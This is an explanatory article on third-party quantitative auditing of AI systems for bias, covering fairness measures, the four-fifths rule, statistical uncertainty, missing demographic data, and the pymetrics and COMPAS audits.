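# Third-party quantitative auditing of AI systems for bias and other harms

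## What a third-party quantitative audit is

A third-party quantitative audit of an AI system is an assessment by someone who does not build, sell or use the system. The auditor measures how the system behaves and compares the result with a stated claim or standard. The auditor usually looks for unequal treatment of groups, errors, or other harm to people. The system might rank job applicants, allocate medical care, recognise faces or answer questions. The company that builds the system is its developer, and the employer, hospital or agency that uses it on people is its deployer.

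*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) observed that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an "audit". *Auditing AI* (Aidinoff, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) defines the word more strictly, as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to a system (quoted in *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos, 2026). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the criteria must exist before the audit starts.

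The word "quantitative" narrows the term further, to audits whose main product is a number and a threshold to compare it with. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits of whole companies, in which the auditor interviews staff and examines information security and safety decisions as well as models.

### The parts of an audit

An audit of this kind needs a claim or standard, a population, a measure, a sample, a threshold and a report. In 2020 a team of academics, Wilson and colleagues, carried out an audit with all six, of a hiring tool from the company pymetrics. Candidates played games based on neuroscience research. According to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), pymetrics had trained a statistical model on the game results of top performers in each role, and used it to score how well new candidates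 fitted the role. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes the steps of the audit.

pymetrics claimed that its tool did not disadvantage any protected group, meaning people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. To make this claim testable, the company had adopted the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb from federal guidelines of 1978. Using an outside rule matters because a company that writes its own test can make it easy to pass. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* reserves the word "audit" for checks against outside standards, and calls a check against a firm's own goals an "assessment", which it treats as weaker. Google once submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services in the same period.

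The population is the set of people for whom the finding is supposed to hold. pymetrics trained its models on information from each client about the firm and the job, so the relevant population was the candidates for that job at that firm. A good result for one client's sales candidates would be weak evidence of a good result for another client's engineering candidates.

The four-fifths rule uses the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The auditor divides each group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio. The threshold is 0.8, so if the tool recommends 50 of every 100 men, it must recommend at least 40 of every 100 women. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes the rule as the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States.

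In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) urges auditors to set the threshold before they run the test, because choosing it later makes it easier to explain away a bad result. A threshold set early is not necessarily meaningful, and Bogen lists 0.8 among the cut-offs that can give an audit artificial confidence. The parties may also disagree on the measure. When an outside monitor examined the lending company Upstart for discrimination, the two sides reached an impasse over how to treat statistical uncertainty when comparing lending models.

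The sample consists of the cases that the auditor examines. Wilson's team read pymetrics' code and ran it on deliberately biased data instead of examining past candidates, the more obvious choice, as Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues recount in *Who Audits the Auditors?*. The team wanted to know whether the company had implemented its own four-fifths check correctly and whether hidden assumptions could make the check fail. The sample suited those questions but was much less suited to showing how real applicants had fared.

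The audit ends with a report. Wilson's team published a peer-reviewed paper, along with the contract, the audit protocol and the budget. pymetrics had a chance to update its system before publication, and the tool stayed in operation afterwards.

### First, second and third parties

Costanza-Chock and colleagues sort audits by the auditor's relation to the company being audited. Employees carry out a first-party audit, and contractors carry out a second-party audit. A third-party auditor has no contract with the company. For example, the news organisation ProPublica was a third-party auditor when it analysed a tool that scored criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending.

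Under this scheme, the pymetrics audit was second-party because the company funded it. But pymetrics marketed it as a "third-party audit," and members of the research community that had published the paper objected in an open letter, citing the funding and the pymetrics employees among the co-authors.

Sources use "external" and "third-party" differently, so readers cannot tell from either word alone who paid for an audit. Cen and Alur call outside auditors hired by the company "external" and reserve "third-party" for those it did not hire. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes external audits as the work of "independent third-party auditors", a group that includes recognised audit firms.

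A contract gives the auditor access that an uninvited outsider rarely gets: documents, staff who can explain the code, and products not yet on the market. It also gives the auditor a reason to be gentle, because this client or a similar one may offer more work. Bogen therefore asks who decides, under the contract's terms, which systems the auditor may examine, which questions to ask, and which findings become public.

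Two paid audits of hiring tools were set up very differently. The auditing firm ORCAA examined video-interview software for HireVue, which required people to accept a legal agreement before reading the report. The report did not disclose how much influence HireVue had over the wording. Pymetrics paid its auditors through a grant to their university before they delivered their results, and the contract barred the company from editing or suppressing findings, except to protect proprietary information. The pymetrics arrangement is better, though it did not satisfy the critics.

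An organization can also cooperate with an audit without paying for it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona, had the agency's cooperation but was part of a research project funded by an EU grant. The simplest usage is to call any outside auditor a third party and to say so whenever the audited company paid.

### Evaluations, red teams, impact assessments and certificates

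pymetrics ran the four-fifths test on every model before delivery, and it released its testing software to the public. The arithmetic was the same as an outside auditor's would have been. Such a test is an internal evaluation, and what separates it from an audit is who runs it and what becomes of a bad result. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure on in-house safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early when a launch date is near. Outsiders also seldom see the results. Internal work can still have large effects: Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after its own review found that it discriminated against women. That case made headlines in 2018 partly because the public so rarely learns of one.

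Red teaming is a search for failures in which testers choose the inputs most likely to provoke bad outputs. A red team that gets a recruitment chatbot to insult an applicant has shown that this can happen, but has not measured how often it happens to ordinary applicants. Some red teams do follow fixed protocols to estimate how common a failure is, and their work is then close to an audit.

An impact assessment is a review of how a system could affect people, often done before anyone has used it. Canada's federal government requires one for its automated decision systems. In 2024, Cen and Alur described that assessment as a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. An institution can complete a questionnaire like this without measuring any of the system's outputs.

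A certificate is a document stating that a system or company meets a standard. An audit can supply the evidence for one if a standard exists. For AI, there is often no standard, or auditors do not use the one that exists. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of AI systems as integrated wholes, found that fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. More than half did not specify who the auditor was. Under the stricter definitions, much of what is called an audit is an evaluation.

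### Harms that auditors can count

Unequal allocation, in which a system gives one group less of something scarce, is the harm closest to discrimination law. Amazon's abandoned hiring algorithm is one example. Another is LYFT, a scheme for prioritizing kidney transplant patients. Its auditors measured differences by age, gender, geography and race, according to HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a review of the book of that name.

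A product can also work less well for some users. *Gender Shades* tested commercial software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, and compared error rates across combinations of gender and skin tone. Bogen reports that three major providers later reduced the gaps substantially, and that the researchers credit their own choice of one defined measure.

Demeaning content is harder to measure. Auditors usually use a toxicity test, in which they give a language model a set of prompts and calculate the share of replies that human raters, or another program, mark as abusive. The result depends heavily on what the raters regard as abuse.

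An audit can detect some harmful errors without comparing groups. For example, a public system in Michigan wrongly accused 20,000 people of fraudulently seeking unemployment payments. The researcher Deborah Raji cites this case in The Stanford Daily's *UC Berkeley Ph.D. student proposes third-party auditor system to improve AI*.

*Opening AI's Black Box* (Penn Engineering, 2026), a University of Pennsylvania interview with the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, describes a recent audit for unsafe advice. Metaxa's group compiled the abortion laws of all 50 US states, asked several chatbots questions that real people might ask, and checked thousands of answers against the law. Average accuracy was about 78%, ranging from 99% in Vermont to 44% in North Dakota. Answers were generally least accurate where the law was most restrictive, so the audit also found worse service for some users. The group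 estimates that wrong answers put more than 1.3 million people at risk of being misled at any given time.

Other harms escape this treatment. Diakopoulos notes that some become visible only over a long period, which a test at one moment will miss.

### Black-box and white-box access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see the outputs, like someone using a chatbot. An auditor with white-box access can also see the system's internal workings, such as the model's parameters and source code. For the hiring tool, a black-box auditor would submit invented game results and record the scores, while a white-box auditor could inspect the model to find out which results raised or lowered a score. Some auditors also get "outside-the-box" information, such as the model's training data.

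A system can pass a test of its outputs while relying on stereotypes that the outputs do not reveal. Cen and Alur nonetheless regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, and as valuable because an auditor can be certain that what it reveals comes from the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) instead emphasizes the limits of such access. Auditors often have no other kind of access. Metaxa says that they typically work from the outside, without the company's consent, whereas a company under a financial audit has to hand over its records.

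### From housing tests to online platforms

Auditing for discrimination predates AI. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups and researchers worked together to gather evidence of racial discrimination, as Vecchione and colleagues recount. Civil rights statutes did not yet exist, so the groups used the evidence to persuade people. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large-scale tests. Researchers matched Black and white testers on everything they could except race, sent them to ask about the same homes, and compared how they were treated. The results showed discrimination across the country and influenced federal policy.

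Researchers later replaced the testers with written applications. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with invented résumés, four to each employer, and varied the names. Résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than comparable ones with Black-sounding names. This means that résumés with Black-sounding names drew about a third fewer callbacks, though some later accounts overstate the gap by saying Black applicants were half as likely to hear back. Such correspondence studies gave researchers more control and far larger samples, but they also excluded the communities that had helped run the earlier tests, a loss that Vecchione and colleagues regret.

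Computer systems had come under similar scrutiny by the early 1980s. American Airlines ran a reservation system for travel agents, SABRE, and competitors noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results. They compiled the evidence, and the Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. The airline's president replied that it had built the system to give its own flights preferential display. The Board eventually banned the practice.

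Members of the group that later wrote *Auditing AI* coined the term "algorithm audit" in 2014. Researchers were by then studying online platforms, and they automated the correspondence study with "sock puppets", programs that pose as users. This let them vary one trait of an invented user and record what the platform showed. Other researchers asked real users to share what they had seen, which was more realistic but gave up experimental control.

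In the social sciences, an audit study is by definition an experiment, but auditors of AI can get their numbers in three ways. They can analyse records of real decisions, such as which applicants a hiring tool recommended last year. They can run a controlled experiment, for instance by submitting the same application twice under different names. Or they can compare systems by testing each one on the same benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule.

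## How auditors measure disparities and how sure they can be

Auditors usually compare rates between groups, whether they use records, experiments or benchmarks. The arithmetic is simple, but the auditor has to choose which rates to compare and work out how much of a difference could be due to chance.

Take an invented hiring tool that selects 200 of 400 white applicants and 38 of 100 Black applicants. Suppose that all 500 then do a work trial, including those the tool rejected, so the auditor knows who could do the job. (In practice employers seldom learn this about people they turned away.)

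| Outcome | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, passed the trial | 160 | 24 |
| Selected, failed the trial | 40 | 14 |
| Rejected, passed the trial | 40 | 6 |
| Rejected, failed the trial | 160 | 56 |
| Total | 400 | 100 |

### Measures of disparity

The selection rate is 50% for white applicants and 38% for Black applicants. The demographic parity gap, or statistical parity difference, is the difference between the two rates, here 12 percentage points. The impact ratio is 38 divided by 50, or 0.76, just below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

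The same disparity can look small as a gap and large as a ratio. If a tool selects 10% of men and 5% of women, the gap is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 0.5, well below the 0.8 minimum set by the four-fifths rule. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) expresses the rule as a limit of 0.2 on the gap, which is a different test that this tool would pass.

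Some tools score applicants but leave the selection to the employer. *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* (Brown, 2026) explains that for these tools, New York City's bias audit law uses a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. The auditor then divides one group's scoring rate by another's, as with selection rates. Brown runs BABL AI, which sells these audits.

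None of these measures takes account of who could do the job. Three others do:

| Measure | Who counts | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | share selected, of those who failed the trial | 40 of 200 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| False negative rate | share rejected, of those who passed | 40 of 200 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Precision | share who passed, of those selected | 160 of 200 (80%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |

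A tool satisfies equalised odds if its false positive rate and its false negative rate are each the same in every group. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), defines it as equal true positive and false positive rates. The two definitions are equivalent because the true positive rate is 100% minus the false negative rate, so here a false negative rate of 20% means a true positive rate of 80%. A looser standard, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* uses the difference in true positive rates alongside the impact ratio.

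A tool is calibrated across groups if a given score means the same real probability in every group. For example, if white applicants with a score of 70 pass the trial 60% of the time, Black applicants with that score should too. The invented tool in effect has two scores, "select" and "reject". White applicants it selects have an 80% chance of passing, while Black applicants it selects have a 63% chance, so the tool is not calibrated across groups.

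So this tool satisfies equalised odds exactly, falls short of the four-fifths rule and is not calibrated. This conflict is provably unavoidable for imperfect tools when the groups differ in the share of people who would pass, so better engineering would not necessarily remove it. For example, in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) trained models on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and compared men with women. On one dataset, an ordinary model had a gap of 17 points in selection rates and 7.5 points in true positive rates. A version trained to equalise selection rates cut the gap in selection rates to 0.4 points, but had a gap of 32 points in true positive rates.

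The choice of measure should depend on who is harmed by a mistake. In hiring, a false negative denies a capable applicant a job. When a court uses a tool to predict reoffending, a defendant may lose their freedom because of a false positive. The error rates also depend on the outcome data used to check the predictions. If supervisors unfairly mark Black trainees down in the work trial, every measure that uses the trial results will reflect that bias.

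All these measures compare whole groups, which Ferrara argues can mislead in two ways. A gap may come from a legitimate feature that is more common in one group, such as a relevant qualification. Or a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the totals. For the first problem, Ferrara proposes removing the part of a ranking that legitimate features explain and testing whether the rest still depends on the protected trait. For the second, Ferrara compares how much each feature contributed to each decision, and trains a second model to guess a person's group from those contributions. If the guesses beat chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. Both methods require auditors to judge what counts as legitimate, because statistics cannot settle that.

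### Confidence intervals and sample size

The impact ratio of 0.76 is exact for these 500 people. But auditors usually want to know how the tool treats applicants in general, and these 500 are only a sample. Another 500 would have produced a somewhat different ratio. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true ratio in about 95 of 100 such samples.

A common method for ratios works on logarithms, because a ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, and taking the logarithm makes its random variation more symmetrical. The natural logarithm of 0.76 is −0.274. Its standard error, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, is

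√(1/38 − 1/100 + 1/200 − 1/400) ≈ 0.137

The auditor adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts the results back to ratios, which gives an interval from about 0.58 to 0.99. The auditor can report a disparity because the interval excludes 1, but cannot tell whether the tool's true ratio falls below the four-fifths threshold, since the interval includes 0.8.

With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to about 0.70 to 0.83, which still includes 0.8. The auditor would need nearly 14,000 applicants, more than 27 times the original number, to bring the upper end below 0.8. If the true ratio were 0.5, the auditor would need far fewer, because 0.5 is much further from the threshold.

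Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Even with an unlimited number of white applicants, the interval would shrink only to about 0.59 to 0.98. Error rates are less certain because they use only part of each group. The false negative rate for Black applicants is estimated from the 30 who passed the trial, so its interval is roughly 10% to 37%. The tool satisfied equalised odds exactly in this sample, but that is weak evidence that it does so in general.

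An auditor can calculate the necessary sample size before collecting data. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) provides formulas for gaps in selection rates and in error rates, and notes that few studies of fairness audits deal with the statistics. The calculation depends on power, the probability that the audit will detect a real disparity. If the invented tool's true selection rates are 50% and 38%, an audit of this size has a power of only about 58%. To reach 80%, a common target, it would need about 170 Black and 670 white applicants. An audit with low power that finds no disparity is therefore poor evidence of fairness, though a company could easily present it as a clean result.

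### The four-fifths rule and significance tests

In a significance test, the auditor assumes that the tool selects both groups at the same rate in the long run, and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. This probability is the p-value. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is statistically significant. The chi-squared test, a standard test for tables of counts, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the invented tool.

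Here the significance test and the four-fifths rule agree, but often they do not. The rule depends only on the size of the disparity, while a p-value also depends on the number of people. Suppose an employer selects 5 of 10 white applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.6, well under the 0.8 threshold, but the difference is far from significant, and selecting one more Black applicant would have raised the ratio to 0.8. Now suppose a tool selects 50% of 20,000 white applicants and 48% of 5,000 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.96, well above the threshold, yet the p-value is about 0.01. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies on the ratio because even minor differences become significant with thousands of applicants.

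*An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (Greenberg, 1979) showed that false alarms and missed cases can also be common under the four-fifths rule. Their frequency depends heavily on the selection rate. For example, a fair tool might select Black and white applicants at the same true rate, with 400 white and 100 Black applicants as before. The Black impact ratio will then fall below 0.8 by chance in about 3% of audits if that rate is 50%, and in about a quarter of them if it is 10%, as it might be for a popular job.

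The official text of the rule allows for some of this, since the threshold holds only "generally" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged applicants from one group. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers. Many software tools implement only the threshold.

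*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) also criticises those tools for confusing a ratio with a legal concept. Programmers call the four-fifths ratio "disparate impact", but in law the term means that an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. To establish a case, a plaintiff needs a suitable statistical comparison and a causal link between the practice and the result. For the comparison, courts tend to prefer significance tests to the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that courts apply these tests after the fact, to decide whether a practice deserves closer scrutiny, whereas developers use them as a target while building a model. A developer who adjusts a model until its ratio reaches 0.81 on one set of applicants has partly fitted it to chance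 features of that sample, and the ratio for the next set may well be 0.75.

The rule's official status in the United States is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) violate the Constitution. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for its review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Ogletree reported in July that the agency planned to issue a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. The underlying statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, still allows private plaintiffs and state agencies to bring disparate-impact cases, and some state and local laws go further than federal law. Auditors will probably keep calculating impact ratios, but the 0.8 threshold could lose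 much of its federal backing.

### Many groups and few people

So far the auditor has compared two groups once, but a real audit may cover several races, both sexes, several age bands and more than one measure. Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real disparity. Over 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. The same applicants usually appear in several of an audit's tests, so the tests are not independent and the true figure tends to be somewhat lower.

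The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 14 tests, a result needs a p-value below about 0.0036. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm under 5%, but the auditor misses more real disparities. The invented tool's p-value of 0.03 would no longer be statistically significant. An auditor who makes the correction should therefore expect to need more data. Without the correction, the auditor should at least report the number of comparisons. Ferrara and colleagues warn that auditors can choose whichever measure suits their purpose, and urge them to report every measure they tested.

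The four-fifths rule can also be unreliable when there are many groups, because it compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, even if that group is very small. If only four Native American applicants applied to the invented employer and the tool selected three, their 75% rate would become the standard for everyone else. The impact ratio would fall to 0.51 for Black applicants and 0.67 for white applicants.

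Small groups are hard to avoid in an intersectional analysis, which looks at groups defined by combinations of traits, such as Black women over 45. These groups matter because a tool can treat women and Black people acceptably on average and still treat Black women badly. But the number of groups grows quickly as traits are combined. Ferrara and colleagues used data on COMPAS, the tool for scoring criminal defendants that ProPublica audited. The data's six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes make 36 groups, some with very few people.

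Ferrara and colleagues calculated how extreme a result must be to show a statistically significant disadvantage for a small group. If a system rejects half of all people, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections. If it rejects 90%, even a group in which everyone is rejected needs at least 35 members. Smaller groups fall in what the paper calls the "no-power" zone, where no result could be significant. Many employers reject more than 90% of applicants, so an auditor may be unable to report a significant result for the people most exposed to combined discrimination. Pooling several years of records would help if the tool has not changed over that period. A controlled experiment avoids the shortage because the auditor can invent as many applicants as the budget allows.

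### Tests that adapt to the data

Ferrara and colleagues want auditors to replace the fixed threshold with a test that accounts for the size of each group. The auditor counts the selected and rejected people inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor calculates an ordinary confidence interval for the gap in selection rates. The invented tool meets this condition, and its interval runs from about 1 to 23 percentage points.

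If any count is smaller, the auditor uses a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption about what is plausible and updates it with the data. The default assumption is that every possible division of people among the four cells is equally plausible. A computer draws many divisions that fit the actual counts, calculates the gap in each, and takes the middle 95% of those gaps as the interval. With either method, the auditor reports a violation if the interval excludes zero.

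The team compared the new test with a fixed limit of 10 percentage points by training and auditing a model on 20 random splits each of the COMPAS data and census data. For one small group, the fixed limit flagged a violation in roughly half the splits, depending on who was in the test set, while the new test found none in any split. For a large group, the new test detected a real gap below the limit. The new test's consistency is an improvement, but in a small group it may only reflect low statistical power, because a test that can hardly ever detect a violation will also give consistent results.

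Other work addresses when to stop collecting data. An auditor who has to query a company's system may pay for each query or face a cap, and will want to stop once the answer is clear. With an ordinary significance test, repeatedly checking the results and stopping once they look clear is a mistake, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. A sequential test has stopping boundaries designed for repeated checks.

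Pitsiorlas and colleagues built such a test for a rule that allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points. After each query, a program finds the pair of rates that best fits the results among pairs that exceed the limit, and the best-fitting pair among those within it. If the first pair makes the results at least 16 times as probable as the second does, the auditor declares a violation. If the second makes them about five times as probable as the first does, the auditor declares compliance. Otherwise the auditor continues querying, and the audit is inconclusive if it reaches neither threshold within 4,000 queries.

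The researchers ran each audit 20 times. These are the results for their standard model on two sets of census data, Adult and a sample from California, when the auditor saw only its decisions:

| Dataset and measure | Actual gap (points) | Average queries | Runs with the right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, selection rates | 17.2 | 191 | 100% |
| California, selection rates | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% |
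| California, true positive rates | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% |
| Adult, true positive rates | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% |

All the other runs for this model were inconclusive, and none gave a wrong verdict, but a second, less thoroughly trained model produced a few false alarms. The sequential test needs a much smaller sample than a conventional test when the gap is far above the limit, but only a slightly smaller one when the gap is close to it. A conventional test with the full sample was right in at least 95% of runs, but part of that comparison is unfair to the sequential test. For true positive rates on Adult, the conventional test used all 3,362 relevant people in the pool, and the researchers defined the right answer as the gap among those same people. They took the sequential test's boundaries from the theory of simpler tests and do not claim that these guarantee particular error rates.

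Auditors who monitor many groups over time must account for both repeated looks at the data and multiple comparisons. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) studies this setting.

The two approaches also test different claims. Ferrara and colleagues test whether the gap is zero, and with enough data almost any system will fail. Pitsiorlas and colleagues test whether the gap exceeds a limit, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know. Someone must still decide who benefits from an inconclusive result. The invented tool's interval runs from 0.58 to 0.99, so the tool passes if the auditor must prove a breach and fails if the company must prove compliance. Putting the burden of proof on the auditor gives companies a reason to keep audits small, while putting it on companies gives them a reason to supply more data.

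### Missing demographic data

All these calculations require the auditor to know each applicant's group, which often nobody has recorded. Brown says the best case is real applicant data with self-declared traits, but that vendors more often bring little or none. Such data may become even scarcer in the United States, since Ogletree reports that the EEOC also plans to drop its requirement that employers keep records for analysing selection by race, sex and ethnicity.

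Suppose the invented employer had another 100 applicants, all either Black or white, who did not state their race, and the tool selected 50 of them. Many auditors would leave them out and still report 0.76. That is reasonable only if, within each race, applicants who did not state their race were selected at about the same rate as those who did.

Without that assumption, the auditor can still calculate the lowest and highest possible ratios of Black to white selection rates. If the 50 selected people were all white and the 50 rejected people all Black, the tool selected 250 of 450 white applicants and 38 of 150 Black applicants, and the ratio is about 0.46. If the reverse was true, the tool selected 200 of 450 white applicants and 88 of 150 Black applicants, the ratio is 1.32, and white applicants are the group that falls short of the four-fifths rule. The true ratio is probably well inside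 this range, but the data alone cannot rule out either end, and the range does not yet include sampling error.

Brown says vendors without demographic records can run the tool on synthetic or representative test data from elsewhere, or infer people's traits from other information. The test cases may look little like the real applicants. Inference keeps the real applicants but adds errors. Brown says a lack of demographic data is "not disqualifying" if the auditor documents the method, and recommends consulting a privacy specialist first. Documentation lets readers judge the method but does not make the estimate more accurate.

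Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding is a widely used way to infer race. It starts with census data on the racial make-up of people who share a person's surname, then adjusts for where the person lives. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and an applicant with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The method then puts the odds that the applicant is Black at two to one, a probability of 67%. The calculation assumes that, within each race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated.

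Mistakes in these guesses tend to hide disparities. In the original example of 500 applicants, the method might label 20% of the Black applicants as white and 10% of the white applicants as Black, regardless of whether the tool selected them. The group labelled Black would then contain 80 Black and 40 white people and have a selection rate of 42%, while the group labelled white would have a rate of about 49%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.76 to about 0.85, and the tool would pass the four-fifths rule only because of the labelling errors.

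The errors can also exaggerate a disparity. Black applicants whom the method misclassifies as white are likely to live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and may have had advantages that the tool rewards. If the tool selected 14 of those 20, and only 24 of the other 80 Black applicants, the ratio falls to about 0.72. Using each person's probability instead of a firm label avoids some misclassification, but not this problem. The auditor needs self-declared race for at least some applicants, together with the tool's decisions about them, to find out whether the errors understate or exaggerate the disparity.

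## Audits that use records of real decisions

The auditor obtains the scores or decisions that a system gave to real people, finds out what happened to those people later, and compares the results between groups. The method works even when the system's formula is secret, because nobody has to run the system again. But the auditor needs each person's score or decision, later outcome and group, and different organisations often hold these data.

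### How auditors get the records

Government agencies are usually the easiest source of records because open-records laws cover them, but requests can still take a long time. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2025) says it fought for over a year to get code and data in earlier investigations and was surprised when Amsterdam complied immediately.

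Companies seldom have such a duty, so researchers may instead work with an institution that uses the system, such as a hospital, and already has the scores and the outcomes. Institutions sometimes release records by accident. Rotterdam agreed to show journalists the outline of its welfare fraud algorithm and mistakenly sent them the training data too, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). In a lawsuit, a court can order one side to give records to the other, although it may also restrict what anyone can publish from them.

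### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

Northpointe (now equivant), the developer of COMPAS, calculates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The company keeps the calculation secret, as ProPublica reported in 2016.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the audit step by step. The reporters chose Broward County, Florida, partly for the state's strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to county criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong.

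COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low". ProPublica treated any higher score as a prediction of reoffending, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The error analysis covered 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white:

| Result | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
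| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

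Northpointe analysed the same data and "unequivocally" rejected ProPublica's conclusion in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. It mainly argued that precision was about the same for both races, so a higher score meant much the same thing whoever received it. Other critics showed that the scores were calibrated across races, and some objected that ProPublica had set the cut-off for high risk too low. But the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that large gaps in the error rates remained even when only scores above 7 counted as high risk.

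Northpointe also found technical mistakes. In one of ProPublica's datasets, some time periods overlapped when they should not have. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* admits the error, which affected four of 10,985 defendants and did not change the results of the analysis.

Barenstein later found a more serious mistake, described in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). ProPublica had dropped people without a new arrest if it had less than two years of data on them, but had not applied the same cut-off to reoffenders. The dataset therefore contained too many reoffenders, and its two-year reoffending rate was 45%, compared with 36% in Barenstein's corrected version. This matters for anyone who uses the dataset to study reoffending, and many researchers have used it to test definitions of fairness. The mistake has little effect on ProPublica's main finding, because a false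 positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend.

### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe mostly agreed about the counts but disagreed about which rates to compare. Their two standards conflict whenever the share of people who reoffend, called the base rate, differs between groups.

A tool can have the same precision and false negative rate in two groups but wrongly flag people in one group more often. Suppose the precision is 60% and the false negative rate is 40% in two groups of 1,000 defendants. If 500 people in the first group will reoffend, the tool flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 200 people who will not reoffend, which is 40% of the 500 such people in the group. If 300 people in the second group will reoffend, the tool flags 180 of them, along with 120 of the 700 who will not, or 17%. Someone who will not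 reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second.

Chouldechova expresses this as an equation, where p is the base rate, PPV is the precision (or positive predictive value), and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. Multiplying by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of wrong flags for each correct one, gives the share of the group it flags wrongly. Dividing by 1 − p turns this into a share of the people who will not reoffend. For the two imagined groups, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the equation gives the same 40% and 17%.

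In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for both races, equal to its overall figures of 61% and 37%, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. By this calculation, the difference in base rates accounts for most but not all of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found.

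Chouldechova showed that a tool with equal precision in two groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates if the base rates differ. All three measures can be equal if the base rates are equal. They can also be equal if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, because its precision is then 1 and its false positive rate is zero in both groups.

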